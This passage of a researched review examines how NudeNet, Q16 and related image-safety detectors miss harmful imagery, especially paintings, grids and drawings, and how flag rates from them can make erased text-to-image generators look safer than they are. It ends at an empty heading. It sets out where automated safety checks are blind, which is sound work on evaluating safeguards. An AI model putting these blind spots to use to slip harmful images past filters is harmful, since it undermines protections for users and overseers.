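# Blind spots of NudeNet, Q16 and similar image-safety detectors

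## What NudeNet, Q16 and similar detectors do, and how safety numbers are made from them

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from very large collections of web images, and they can produce nudity, gore or hateful symbols, sometimes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Researchers trying to make these generators safer need to measure their results, but few want to check tens of thousands of such images by eye. Instead they use a detector, a program that labels an image, or a region of it, as harmful or not. They usually report a flag rate, which is the share of generated images that the detector marks as harmful. They often use two free detectors, NudeNet, which locates body parts, and Q16, which sorts images into acceptable and inappropriate ones. Both miss some content that a person recognises at once, so the flag rate can make a generator look safer than it is.

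*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to steer Stable Diffusion away from a written list of unwanted concepts while it generates an image. On prompts in the paper's sexual category, Q16 and NudeNet together flagged 35% of the ordinary generator's images and 23% of those made with the method's weakest setting, a fall of about a third. The paper also warns that this setting may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic pictures but not in artistic imagery such as oil paintings, where a viewer would still see a nude. It gives no human count to support the warning, so these figures don't show how far the detectors' results differ from what viewers would see. The scoring rule adds to the problem because it counts only exposed genitalia from NudeNet's output, so many painted nudes would pass that half of the test even if the detector were flawless.

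### NudeNet

The current NudeNet is an object detector. For each body part or face it detects in an image, it returns a label, a bounding box, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The documentation for version 3.4.2 of notAI-tech's *NudeNet* lists 18 labels. Nine are for exposed body parts, including bellies, feet and armpits as well as breasts, buttocks and genitalia. Seven are for covered parts, and two are for faces.

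NudeNet has no label for "nude". The researcher decides afterwards what counts as nudity, by choosing which labels matter and setting a threshold that the score must pass. For one sample image, the documentation lists an exposed belly (0.85), a female face (0.80), two exposed breasts (0.80 and 0.77), an exposed armpit (0.70) and exposed female genitalia (0.68). A researcher who counts every exposed part gets five detections from this image at a threshold of 0.6 and three at 0.75. One who asks only whether the image contains any exposed part flags it at either threshold, while one who counts only genitalia flags it at 0.6 but not at 0.75.

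The name *NudeNet* also covers several programs. Version 2.0.3, from notAI-tech, came with two tools. One was a classifier, which gave the whole image a probability of being "safe" and a probability of being "unsafe" but did not show where anything was. The other was a detector, which drew boxes around what it found and labelled each box from a set of 16 labels, or six in its "base" form. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of image-safety classifiers, identifies the old classifier as an Xception network, a standard design for labelling whole images. The current detector uses YOLOv8, which finds all the objects in an image in a single pass. The package includes a small model for images of 320 by 320 pixels, and users can download a larger one for 640 by 640.

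Accounts of the training data conflict. According to the developer, notAI-tech, volunteers labelled 12,000 images for the first detector, and the second was trained on 160,000 images labelled automatically, partly using classification heat maps. Qu and colleagues instead give 160,000 as the size of the classifier's training set. The developer's account seems safer to rely on. Qu and colleagues also describe the classifier's training images as real-world, though by their own description the set has categories for drawings and hentai. In the documentation for version 3.4.2, the developer names no training set and appeals for new maintainers, having become busy with other things.

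Error rates quoted "for NudeNet" can come from different versions, and a finding about one version is at best weak evidence about another. Qu and colleagues tested the Xception classifier, whereas the nudity tables in papers on safer generators usually count the boxes a detector draws. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses version 2 on one benchmark and version 3.4 on three others, to match earlier papers.

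### Q16

Q16 takes its name from the sixteenth question in a questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether a dataset contains anything that might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built the program to help people answer it. It labels an image in four steps:

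1. CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one vector space, turns the image *x* into a vector *E*(*x*), its embedding. Q16 uses CLIP as it stands and changes none of its weights.
2. Q16 keeps two further vectors in the same space, one for acceptable content and one for inappropriate content. These are its learned prompts.
3. For each prompt *z* it computes the cosine similarity, *E*(*x*)·*z* / (‖*E*(*x*)‖ ‖*z*‖), which is high when the two vectors point the same way.
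4. A softmax function turns the two similarities into probabilities that add up to one, and the larger decides the label. The output is binary, with no box and no reason.

Q16's two prompts began as ordinary sentences saying roughly that the image is about something positive or something negative. Schramowski and colleagues passed these through CLIP's text encoder, then used gradient descent to adjust the resulting vectors until they separated a set of labelled images as well as possible. The adjusted vectors no longer correspond to any sentence, so people can only infer Q16's definition of "inappropriate" from its training images and from what it flags.

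Q16's training images come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which contains 2,941 photographs rated for moral content by 2,716 people. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate examples and the 712 with a mean above 3.5 as counterexamples, leaving out those in between. On SMID photographs held back from training, the best version reached 96.3% accuracy, and about 60 training images were enough to pass 90%. These results are impressive, but the task was very easy because all the images were real photographs from one database and the doubtful cases had been removed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well Q16 would classify generated images in other styles, such as a watercolour of a street fight.

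Q16 was also originally used for a different purpose, which was to shortlist images for people to inspect. It selected 40,501 of the 1.3 million images in ImageNet. The most common classes among them were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but the selection also included 554 ticks and 397 spiders. Their inclusion hardly matters in a shortlist that people will check, and Schramowski and colleagues advised dataset creators to investigate the selection rather than delete it. When the same output is used as a score, nobody checks the images, so the spiders are counted as harmful.

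### Four other detectors

Stable Diffusion comes with a safety checker. According to Qu and colleagues, it compares the image's CLIP embedding with the text embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts and withholds the image if it is too close to any of them. They list no training set for the checker. LAION, the organisation whose web-scraped datasets were used to train Stable Diffusion, uses an NSFW ("not suitable for work") detector, a small neural network on top of CLIP that deals mainly with nudity and sexual content. This detector was trained on real web images from a subset of LAION-400M.

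MultiHeaded, an earlier detector from the group behind *UnsafeBench*, puts five linear classifiers on top of CLIP, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its training set has only 800 labelled images, but all of them came from text-to-image generators. The Falconsai classifier is a vision transformer that sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw". According to its model card, it was trained on a proprietary set of about 80,000 images.

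Q16 and three of these four start from some version of CLIP. If they all pass an image, that is weaker evidence that the image is safe than if four independent detectors had passed it, because none of them can recover information that its CLIP embedding leaves out.

### Safety fine-tuning and concept erasure

Researchers usually score generators this way after safety fine-tuning or concept erasure. Safety fine-tuning trains a generator further so that it produces less harmful content. Concept erasure changes a generator's weights or its sampling so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. The terms overlap, since fine-tuning is one way to erase a concept. ESD, an erasure method that many papers use as a baseline, fine-tunes the generator to move away from the concept, using a frozen copy of the original as a guide. UCE calculates a change to some of the weights directly,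 without a training run. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights alone and subtracts an "unsafe" direction at each step of sampling. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, also leave the weights alone and shift the generator's internal activations as it runs. They intend their method for hosted services, which makes sense because anyone who has the weights can run the generator without it.

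Papers differ slightly in how they classify methods that edit a generator's weights. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists UCE among the methods that do not change a generator's parameters, though it describes UCE as weight editing. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) groups such edits with training, which makes more sense because both change the parameters.

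Kil and colleagues also report that heavy suppression can make a generator collapse into meaningless noise, which NudeNet and Q16 frequently label as safe. The label is technically correct, since noise contains no nudity. But a generator that has stopped working can therefore get the same flag rate as one that has learned to produce clothed people.

### From prompts to a safety number

Most of the numbers are based on I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of prompts that Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. They described seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) with 26 keywords. They searched for each keyword in Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Many of them look innocent because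 Lexica matches queries to images rather than to the wording of prompts. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. The prompts tend to produce inappropriate images, but none is certain to.

The generator then makes one or more images per prompt. Schramowski and colleagues made ten per prompt, or about 47,000 images for each version of the generator. The detectors label every image, and a rule combines the labels. The most common rule counts an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. The two complement each other, since NudeNet has no label for violence and Qu and colleagues do not list sexual content as something Q16 covers. For most categories, then, only one of the two detectors has relevant training, though the other may also flag some images.

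Even with the rule fixed, there is more than one way to add up the labels. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. With ten images per prompt, it reports both the flag rate, which is the share of all images flagged, and the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. For the unmodified generator FLUX.1 Dev on I2P, the flag rate is 24.74% and the share of prompts is 53.97%. SAeUron, one of the comparison methods, lowers the flag rate to 21.02% but raises the share of prompts to 57.31%. A paper that reported only one of these figures could therefore make SAeUron look modestly better or slightly worse than the unmodified generator.

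Papers on nudity often leave out Q16 and report the number of NudeNet detections over I2P. Konovalova and colleagues report a fall from 612 to 105 for the generator Flux.1[schnell]. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which presents a safety fine-tuning method, reports a fall from 646 to 15 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. One image can add several detections to the total because, as *Selective Amnesia* (2023) points out, NudeNet registers every instance in a picture separately. The totals also include detections that most people would not call nudity. In the breakdown in *ScaleErasure* (2026), exposed armpits make up 485 of the base model's 1,042 detections, so a method could remove nearly half the total by covering armpits. Class lists and thresholds also vary between papers, which helps to explain why *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports only 209 detections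 for the same Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### Recall, precision and specificity

The error in a flag rate depends on how many unsafe images the detector misses and how many safe ones it flags. In a hypothetical example, a generator produces 1,000 images, and human raters and a detector each check all of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |
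| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the detector flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The other 80 are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, here 120 of 160, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless images that the detector leaves unflagged, here 760 of 800, or 95%. The other 40 are false positives. The flag rate is the share of all images that the detector flags, here 160 of 1,000, or 16%. The recognisable-harm rate is the share of all images in which human raters with a written definition see the harmful content, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

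These quantities fit together. If *h* is the recognisable-harm rate,

flag rate = recall × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*).

The flag rate therefore depends on the detector's recall as well as on the amount of harm. If the 200 harmful images were of a kind that the detector catches 30% of the time instead of 60%, it would flag 60 of them, plus the same 40 harmless ones. The flag rate would drop from 16% to 10% even though the images were no less harmful.

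At the other end of the scale false positives take over. If only 20 of the 1,000 images are harmful and the detector is as good as before, it flags 12 of those and 49 harmless ones, and precision falls from 75% to about 20%. Something like this probably happened with Safe Latent Diffusion. At its strongest setting the detectors still flagged 9% of the images, and Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly that level, so most of what remained may have been harmless. (Their main text calls these images false negatives, which must be a slip.)

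The "Q16 or NudeNet" rule counts an image as unsafe if either detector flags it. Its recall is therefore at least as high as that of the better detector, but it also includes every false alarm from both, so its specificity is no higher than that of the worse one.

Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to look at the images the detector did not flag. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports such a manual review. The nudity detector's overall accuracy was between 68% and 73.33%, even on images picked for clearly visible nudity.

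## How much harmful imagery the detectors miss overall

To measure a detector's recall, researchers collect images without using the detector, decide which are harmful, run the detector on all of them, and count how many of the harmful ones it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful images it fails to flag.

Human labels alone don't give a detector's recall. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on making concept erasure work reliably across random seeds, five annotators labeled 2,000 images for each of ten methods as nude or not.

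The annotators and the automated detectors agreed that the paper's own method produced much less nudity than the others, which is good evidence for the method. But this agreement doesn't reveal the detectors' recall, because a detector that missed half of every method's nudes would still rank the methods in the same order. Measuring recall requires comparing the human and detector labels image by image.

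### NudeNet and Q16 on nude images

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, by Renyang Liu and colleagues, compares the labels this way on the DataIGM dataset. Its nudity test set contains 17,600 images: 7,600 from NudeNet's own data, 2,000 from LAION's web images, and 8,000 from Stable Diffusion. Half the images in each group show nudity, and half are harmless counterparts. The researchers generated the Stable Diffusion images from pairs of prompts that differ in whether they ask for a nude person. They counted an image as flagged if NudeNet found at least one of six exposed body parts, which don't include bellies, feet or armpits.

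| Detector | Source of images | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | NudeNet's own data | 99.0% | 49.9% | 99.5% |
| NudeNet | LAION | 98.7% | 51.1% | 99.3% |
| NudeNet | Stable Diffusion | 99.6% | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Q16 | NudeNet's own data | 69.2% | 38.7% | 82.8% |
| Q16 | LAION | 87.5% | 23.3% | 96.7% |
| Q16 | Stable Diffusion | 88.4% | 5.8% | 99.2% |

Liu and colleagues report accuracy rather than specificity. Because half of each group is nude, subtracting the recall from twice the accuracy gives the specificity.

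NudeNet missed about 43% of the nude images in this test, but almost every image it flagged was nude. It flagged about 2,274 of the 4,000 nude images from Stable Diffusion and about 10 of the 4,000 harmless ones. If only one image in 100 were nude, with the same recall and specificity, about 70% of the flagged images would be nude.

The labels are the weak point of this test. Liu and colleagues call the dataset manually selected but don't describe labelling each image, so generated images seem to have been labelled according to their prompts. A generator prompted for a nude may produce a clothed person, or someone standing in deep water, showing none of the six body parts on NudeNet's list. The test would then count a miss even though there was nothing for NudeNet to detect.

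Clothed people probably account for few of the misses. The researchers also trained their own classifier on DataIGM, and it reached 99.0% recall and 99.3% specificity on the Stable Diffusion images. Such results would be very unlikely if many images in the nude group looked just like those in the harmless group. The misses could still include nudes that show none of the listed body parts, since a classifier could recognise those from a bare back.

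The manual review in the paper's appendix addresses that possibility more directly. Liu and colleagues picked 300 easily recognisable nudes from each source and checked NudeNet's output by hand. NudeNet found at least one of the six parts in 68% of the images from its own data, 58% of those from LAION and 73.33% of those from Stable Diffusion. The paper's running text gives the range as 68% to 73.33%, which omits the LAION result. The paper calls this measure "overall accuracy", but it is recall, because it covers only nude images. Choosing obvious cases raised recall by 7 to 18 percentage points, but NudeNet still missed 27% to 42% of them.

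The review also counted errors by individual body part. With six possible parts in each of 300 images, there were 1,800 decisions per source, and NudeNet missed a part in 21.06% of them on its own data, 24.78% on LAION and 11.94% on Stable Diffusion. Because the 1,800 include parts that weren't in the picture, the share of visible parts that NudeNet missed must be higher.

### Whether Q16 covers nudity

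Q16 detected only 5.8% of the Stable Diffusion nudes, but this is a fair criticism only if Q16 is meant to detect nudity, and papers disagree on whether it is. Liu and colleagues describe Q16 as sorting images into safe and harmful, with nudity among the harmful ones. Qu and colleagues say Q16 does not support sexual content and give it no score in that category. They base this on SMID, the photo dataset used to train Q16, whose morally negative concepts include harm, inequality and degradation. Kil and colleagues also don't use Q16 for nudity, but they do use it for six other I2P categories, on the grounds that Q16's prompts were made for inappropriate content in general.

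Qu and colleagues have the better argument, since Q16 learned what counts as "inappropriate" only from its training images. DataIGM also supplies some evidence for their side. Liu and colleagues attribute the 5.8% to the difference between generated and real images, but Q16 also missed most of the nudes in real photographs. Liu and colleagues' classifier, which caught 99.0% of the Stable Diffusion nudes, adds new output layers to a CLIP model with frozen weights, a design close to Q16's. Training on 16,000 similar nudes inflates its score, but the result suggests that CLIP embeddings carry the information needed to recognise nudity. Q16 lacks a pair of prompts fitted to use that information.

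Q16 responds slightly to nudity. In NudeNet's data, it flagged 38.7% of the nudes, compared with 17.2% of the harmless images. In LAION, it flagged 23.3% of the nudes and 3.3% of the harmless images. Some of the nudes may also show violence or degradation, which Q16's training covers.

So the 5.8% partly reflects misuse of Q16, and it would be wrong to quote it as the detector's recall for harmful images in general. It still matters to anyone who scores nudity with the "Q16 or NudeNet" rule, which Konovalova and colleagues, for instance, apply to I2P images. The rule's recall can't exceed the sum of the two detectors' recalls, which is 62.6% on the Stable Diffusion nudes with the settings Liu and colleagues used. The rule would therefore miss at least 37% of those images.

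### Other kinds of harm

*UnsafeBench* covers a much wider range of images. Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of unsafe content from the policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and turned them into 158 search keywords. They used these to collect 12,932 images, real ones from LAION-5B and generated ones from Lexica. Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed on. They dropped 2,786 images as not applicable, mainly because they were blurry or otherwise impossible to judge. That left 10,146 images, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

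Because people looked at every image, these labels are more trustworthy than labels taken from prompts, but they are still uncertain. The published version reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.697, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The preprint by Qu and colleagues gives 0.47 for the same label totals. At either level, people disagree often enough that even a very good detector would not match every label.

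The results take the form of F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It also depends on the share of test images that are unsafe, which makes it hard to compare across categories. A useful baseline is the F1 of a detector that flags every image. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the share of unsafe images, so the counts that Qu and colleagues publish are enough to calculate its F1.

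| Category | Detector | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Sexual | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| Sexual | LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Sexual | MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Sexual | Flagging every image | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Violence | Q16 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Violence | MultiHeaded | 0.247 | 0.533 |
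| Violence | Flagging every image | 0.565 | 0.619 |

NudeNet scores lower than the worthless detector on both real and generated sexual images. This doesn't make NudeNet worse than useless, because F1 doesn't count harmless images correctly left unflagged, and 69% of the real images in this category and 61% of the generated ones are unsafe. But it does show that an F1 of 0.6 is little evidence of a detector's quality on a set like this.

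NudeNet's recall on the generated sexual images lies between 42% and 70%. These limits follow from its F1 score of 0.596 and the counts of 331 unsafe and 213 safe images. Recall would be 42% if NudeNet raised no false alarms and 70% if it flagged every safe image. The same calculation for the real images gives 48% to 70%. The 56.9% that Liu and colleagues found on Stable Diffusion images falls within the first range, although they used different images and probably a different version of NudeNet.

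Three of the four detectors in the sexual category do worse on generated images than on real ones. Part of the drop, though probably only a small part, comes from the smaller share of unsafe images among the generated ones. A detector whose recall and 20% false-alarm rate stayed constant would fall from 0.650 to about 0.635, whereas NudeNet fell to 0.596. Qu and colleagues attribute much of the decline to painted styles and grids of small pictures, and they tested each separately.

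MultiHeaded's F1 on sexual images instead rises from 0.692 to 0.815, even though the change in mix should have lowered it. It was trained only on generated images, so the most likely explanation is that detectors do best on the kind of image they were trained on. But its F1 on hateful images falls from 0.320 to 0.225.

Q16's results are harder to interpret. On violence, its F1 fell from 0.693 on real images to 0.612 on generated ones, while the F1 for flagging every image rose from 0.565 to 0.619, so Q16 did worse on the generated images. In the other eight categories, Q16's F1 moves in the same direction as the F1 for flagging every image. On health-related images, for example, Q16's F1 rises from 0.144 to 0.615, but the share of unsafe images also rises, from 21% to 53%, so the higher F1 is not good evidence that Q16 recognizes generated pictures of illness better than real ones.

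Qu and colleagues also report Q16's error rates for hateful images, which are more informative than F1. Q16 missed 30.6% of the 160 hateful images (about 49) and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the 830 safe ones (about 138). Its recall was about 69%, but its precision was only about 45%, which lowers its F1 to 0.533. The images it missed included some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols, such as a swastika in a tattoo.

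Qu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.665 for the "Q16 or NudeNet" rule across the categories the pair covers, which are all except spam. Flagging every image in those categories would score 0.571. The rule improves on that baseline by a modest 0.094, although many safety numbers depend on it.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree on whether NudeNet does worse on generated images, which are too varied a class to have a single miss rate. In DataIGM its recall is slightly higher on Stable Diffusion images than on real ones, while in *UnsafeBench* its F1 is lower on generated images. The choice of images could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues describe their generated images as having simpler content, which fits the short, direct prompts used to make them. Qu and colleagues took theirs from Lexica, where users publish pictures in many styles.

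*UnsafeBench* also defines harm differently. Its sexual category covers anything meant to arouse sexual excitement, and Qu and colleagues searched for suggestive poses and sensual dancing as well as nudity. A nudity detector isn't designed to flag a clothed dancer, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. The harmless images are also harder to classify. They came from searches for sexual keywords and were then judged safe by annotators, whereas many of the harmless images in DataIGM came from prompts that didn't mention nudity.

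The choice of which labels count as nudity can reverse a result. In *ScaleErasure*'s breakdown of NudeNet detections, the erasure method UCE has 38% fewer detections than the base model over all nine exposed labels, but 8% more (358 against 331) over the six labels that Liu and colleagues use. Counting bellies and armpits will also tend to raise the measured recall on nude images, since a nude person usually shows one or the other, but it will also cause the detector to flag many people at a beach.

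Thresholds vary just as much. Raising the threshold can only remove detections, so recall falls or stays the same, while specificity rises or stays the same. Kil and colleagues set NudeNet's threshold at 0.8 because, they say, lower settings give a high rate of false positives. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* uses 0.75, and Konovalova and colleagues use 0.6. *GEM* (2026), a paper on another erasure method, uses 0.6 for scoring images and 0.2 for censoring the pictures it prints. As the paper points out, an image can therefore appear with a censored patch and still count as safe in the results. A cautious threshold makes sense for protecting readers, but it is odd not to be as cautious when scoring safety.

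There is also evidence that NudeNet flags harmless images. *VisualErase* (2026), which presents an erasure method, examines 118 cases in which an attack tried to make the altered generator produce nudity again. NudeNet flagged 36 of them at a threshold of 0.45. A stricter rule, which required recognisable anatomy, found none. The false alarms came from things like blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets. In a check of 83 images, however, the stricter rule caught only 15 of the 19 positives, so a few of the 36 may have been real. If most were false alarms, NudeNet's specificity on these images was around 70%, compared with 99.8% on the Stable Diffusion images in DataIGM.

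These findings are compatible, because a detector can miss half the nudes in one set of images and raise dozens of false alarms in another. Which error dominates depends on how much nudity the images contain and how strange they look. Attacks on a generator that has been modified to stop it producing nudity may yield very few real nudes and many odd, half-formed bodies, so most of NudeNet's flags will be wrong. Missed nudes matter far more than false alarms when an ordinary generator gets prompts that ask for nudity.

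The studies also tested different versions of NudeNet. Qu and colleagues used the old whole-image classifier, although notAI-tech had begun releasing the 3.0 series in September 2023, before their preprint appeared. Liu and colleagues don't give a version or threshold, but their label names match those that Konovalova and colleagues list for version 3.4.2, released in July 2024, so they probably used a detector from the 3 series. The images from "NudeNet's own data" come from the version 2 dataset, so a series 3 detector may not have been trained on them.

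DataIGM therefore comes closer to testing the current NudeNet, but its recall figures don't apply directly to a particular set-up. Liu and colleagues don't say which of the package's two models they ran. A researcher using the larger model at a threshold of 0.8, for example, would need to label a sample of their own images to find out how many it misses.

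## Testing the detectors on paintings, anime and other stylised images

One recall figure is enough to correct a detector's flag rate if the detector misses every kind of harmful image equally often. NudeNet misses many plain cases, including more than a quarter of the obvious nudes in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, but it may miss some kinds of image more often than others. Stylised images (paintings, drawings, anime and other non-photographic images) are a likely weak spot. There is reasonably good evidence of this for paintings, at least with an older version of NudeNet, but very little evidence either way for anime.

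### What the missed images have in common

Qu and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors that detectors made on *UnsafeBench*. For the sexual category, they used the errors of Stable Diffusion's safety checker, LAION's NSFW detector and NudeNet, and for violence they used those of Q16 and GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI. They turned each image into an embedding with CLIP and grouped the embeddings into four clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of four central points. They then looked at the image closest to the centre of each cluster, treating missed images separately from false alarms.

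The generated sexual images that the detectors missed fell into four clusters, two centred on nudity in an artistic style and two on grids of small pictures. Three of the four clusters of missed violent images centred on artistic violence, such as painted fights.

The clusters describe only the detectors' errors, which weakens this evidence. If half of the harmful images in the test were artistic and style made no difference to the detectors, about half of the missed images would still be artistic. The generated images came from Lexica, where users publish a lot of art, so a high share of artistic images in the test could explain much of the pattern. Qu and colleagues don't report the share of artistic images among the harmful ones the detectors caught, which would be needed to rule this out.

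For comparison, they say the detectors rarely missed realistic nudity in real images, even though the dataset contained plenty of it. That is hard to accept for NudeNet on its own, because it missed at least 30% of the real images in the sexual category, although some of those presumably showed suggestive poses rather than nudity.

### The oil-painting test

Qu and colleagues followed the cluster analysis with a controlled test. They chose 40 realistic images from LAION-5B, 20 sexual ones that NudeNet and LAION's detector had correctly flagged and 20 violent ones that Q16 had correctly flagged. They then used Stable Diffusion to re-render each image as an oil painting at six increasing strengths, and also arranged it in grids of three sizes, which gave 360 variations in total.

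They checked the paintings by hand and removed those in which the content had changed. That left 17 originals, each with all nine of its variations (153 in total), so they seem to have dropped an original altogether if any of its paintings failed the check. The final test had 102 paintings and 51 grids.

The share of correct predictions generally fell as the painting effect got stronger. Qu and colleagues show the percentages only in a chart, and the sample is too small for exact figures to be reliable. They presumably tested each detector only on the category they had chosen it for. If the 17 originals were split about evenly, each detector was tested on eight or nine of them, and a single image would change its result by more than 11 percentage points.

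The design also makes some decline almost inevitable. The detector had classified every original correctly, so its score started at 100% and could only fall. Running a photograph through Stable Diffusion changes small details as well as style, and some borderline images might have fallen below the threshold even if they had still looked like photographs. Re-rendering the same images in a photographic style would have been a useful control. Without it, the test can't separate the effect of a painted style from the effect of re-rendering in any style.

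Still, this test is better evidence than the clusters because it compares each painting with a photograph of the same scene. It shows that a detector can miss harmful content in a painting after catching it in the photograph, even though a person checking the painting would say the content is still there. It doesn't show how often detectors miss harmful paintings in general.

### Why style might matter

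Detectors probably miss nudity in drawings because of the features they learn in training. A detector learns whatever features best separate the harmful and harmless images in its training data. In photographs of nude people, those features probably include skin texture and the gradual shading that makes a body look solid. A drawing can show the same body with outlines and flat colour. A person recognises it immediately, but a detector that depends on texture and shading would give it a lower score, perhaps too low to be flagged.

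This is plausible, but the evidence supports only parts of it. Qu and colleagues show that correct predictions fell when photographs were turned into oil paintings, and they infer that training on real-world images caused the drop. The point about texture and shading is a further inference. Their test hardly addresses it, since an oil painting usually keeps the shading and skin tones of the original. A better test would compare drawings that have shading with drawings of the same subjects that don't.

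Q16 fits the explanation about training fairly well, because its two prompts were tuned only on photographs. The underlying CLIP model learned from 400 million image-text pairs, which must have included many paintings. The weakness is therefore probably in the prompts, as with nudity, and retraining them with some paintings might fix much of it.

NudeNet was probably trained mostly on photographs, but likely not exclusively. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper on suppressed concepts that return when a generator is fine-tuned, reports that NudeNet's classifier was trained on illustrations, such as animations, as well as photos. This fits the drawing and hentai categories that Qu and colleagues list. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) lists the labels in the NudeNet dataset as "safe", "sexy" and "nude". Drawings have no separate label but could be filed under any of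 the three. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found several images of child sexual abuse in the dataset, describes it as more than 700,000 images taken from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. None of these sources gives the number of drawings.

GPT-4V's results also suggest that training on photographs doesn't explain everything. GPT-4V has almost certainly seen a lot of art in training, yet its F1 on violence fell from 0.774 on real images to 0.712 on generated ones, even though a detector that flagged every image would have scored slightly higher on the generated set than on the real one. Painted violence may be harder to judge, but the human annotators in the preprint agreed nearly as well on generated images (a kappa of 0.46) as on real ones (0.49).

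### Anime, cartoons and sketches

A short literature search found no test of NudeNet or Q16 on human-labelled anime, though one may exist. The closest result is in *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, where Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) included 50 manga stills in a test of forensic software. They say NudeNet identified "all the pictures", but they may mean only their separate set of pictures of clothes printed with nude bodies.

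Better measurements exist for other detectors. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used three labelled sets: 800 photographs, half showing nude people; 900 cartoons, 400 of them pornographic; and 1,000 sketches, half of them pornographic. It tested several vision-language models and two moderation models, OpenAI's and Meta's Llama Guard 3. It also cites earlier results for Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services. The table gives recall for some of these models and services.

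| Detector | Photographs | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation model | 67.0% | 93.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (11B) | 83.3% | 97.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 95.8% | 98.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Amazon | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87% | 97% | 81% |

Every detector in the table did better on cartoons than on photographs. However, the harmful cartoons are pornographic, while many of the photographs just show a nude person standing or lying somewhere, sometimes small in the frame. More explicit images are probably easier to catch in any style, so the results don't show that cartoons are easier to classify. Drawn images aren't necessarily hard to classify, though, since the OpenAI model caught 93% of the pornographic cartoons without flagging any of the 500 harmless ones.

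Cartoons and sketches make a fairer comparison because the harmful images in both sets are pornographic. All seven detectors had lower recall on sketches than on cartoons, with drops ranging from 4 percentage points for Amazon's detector to almost 26 for OpenAI's. Sketches usually have less colour and shading, so the drops are some evidence that detectors rely on those cues. The evidence is modest because the two sets came from different collections and could differ in other ways.

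Detectors trained on drawings can do well on them. On the cartoon set, image classifiers trained for the purpose reached 90% to 94% recall, and one trained for sketches reached 94%. *Training Effective Model for Real-Time Detection of NSFW Photos and Drawings* (Zhelonkin and Karpov, 2020) reports 97% accuracy on its own test set for a model that covers both photos and drawings. Specialised tools also exist, such as small detectors on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that locate exposed body parts in anime.

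*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, reports the most informative of these tests on drawings. The researchers trained a classifier, separate from LAION's CLIP-based detector, on about 682,000 images in five classes: drawings, hentai (pornographic anime), neutral photographs, pornography and "sexy" images. Some of the safe drawings came from WikiArt, an online art collection, and Danbooru, an anime image board that also supplied some of the hentai. The test set had 1,000 images per class, which the researchers inspected by hand. The classifier flagged 96.45% of the 3,000 images in the three unsafe classes, so it missed about 107. Even if every missed image was hentai, the classifier caught about 89% of the hentai. Hentai made up only 4% of the training images, so a detector may not need a huge number of drawings to learn to recognise harmful ones.

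This classifier had high recall on drawings, but its precision on generated images was low. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a large collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and images, used what appears to be the same classifier and tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen images that people had labelled. Recall was 97.2% but precision was only 31.5%, so about two of every three flagged images were harmless. Precision is always lower when few images are harmful, but this is still a high rate of false alarms. The paper didn't break them down by style, so we can't tell whether harmless drawings were the main cause.

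### When detectors flag art

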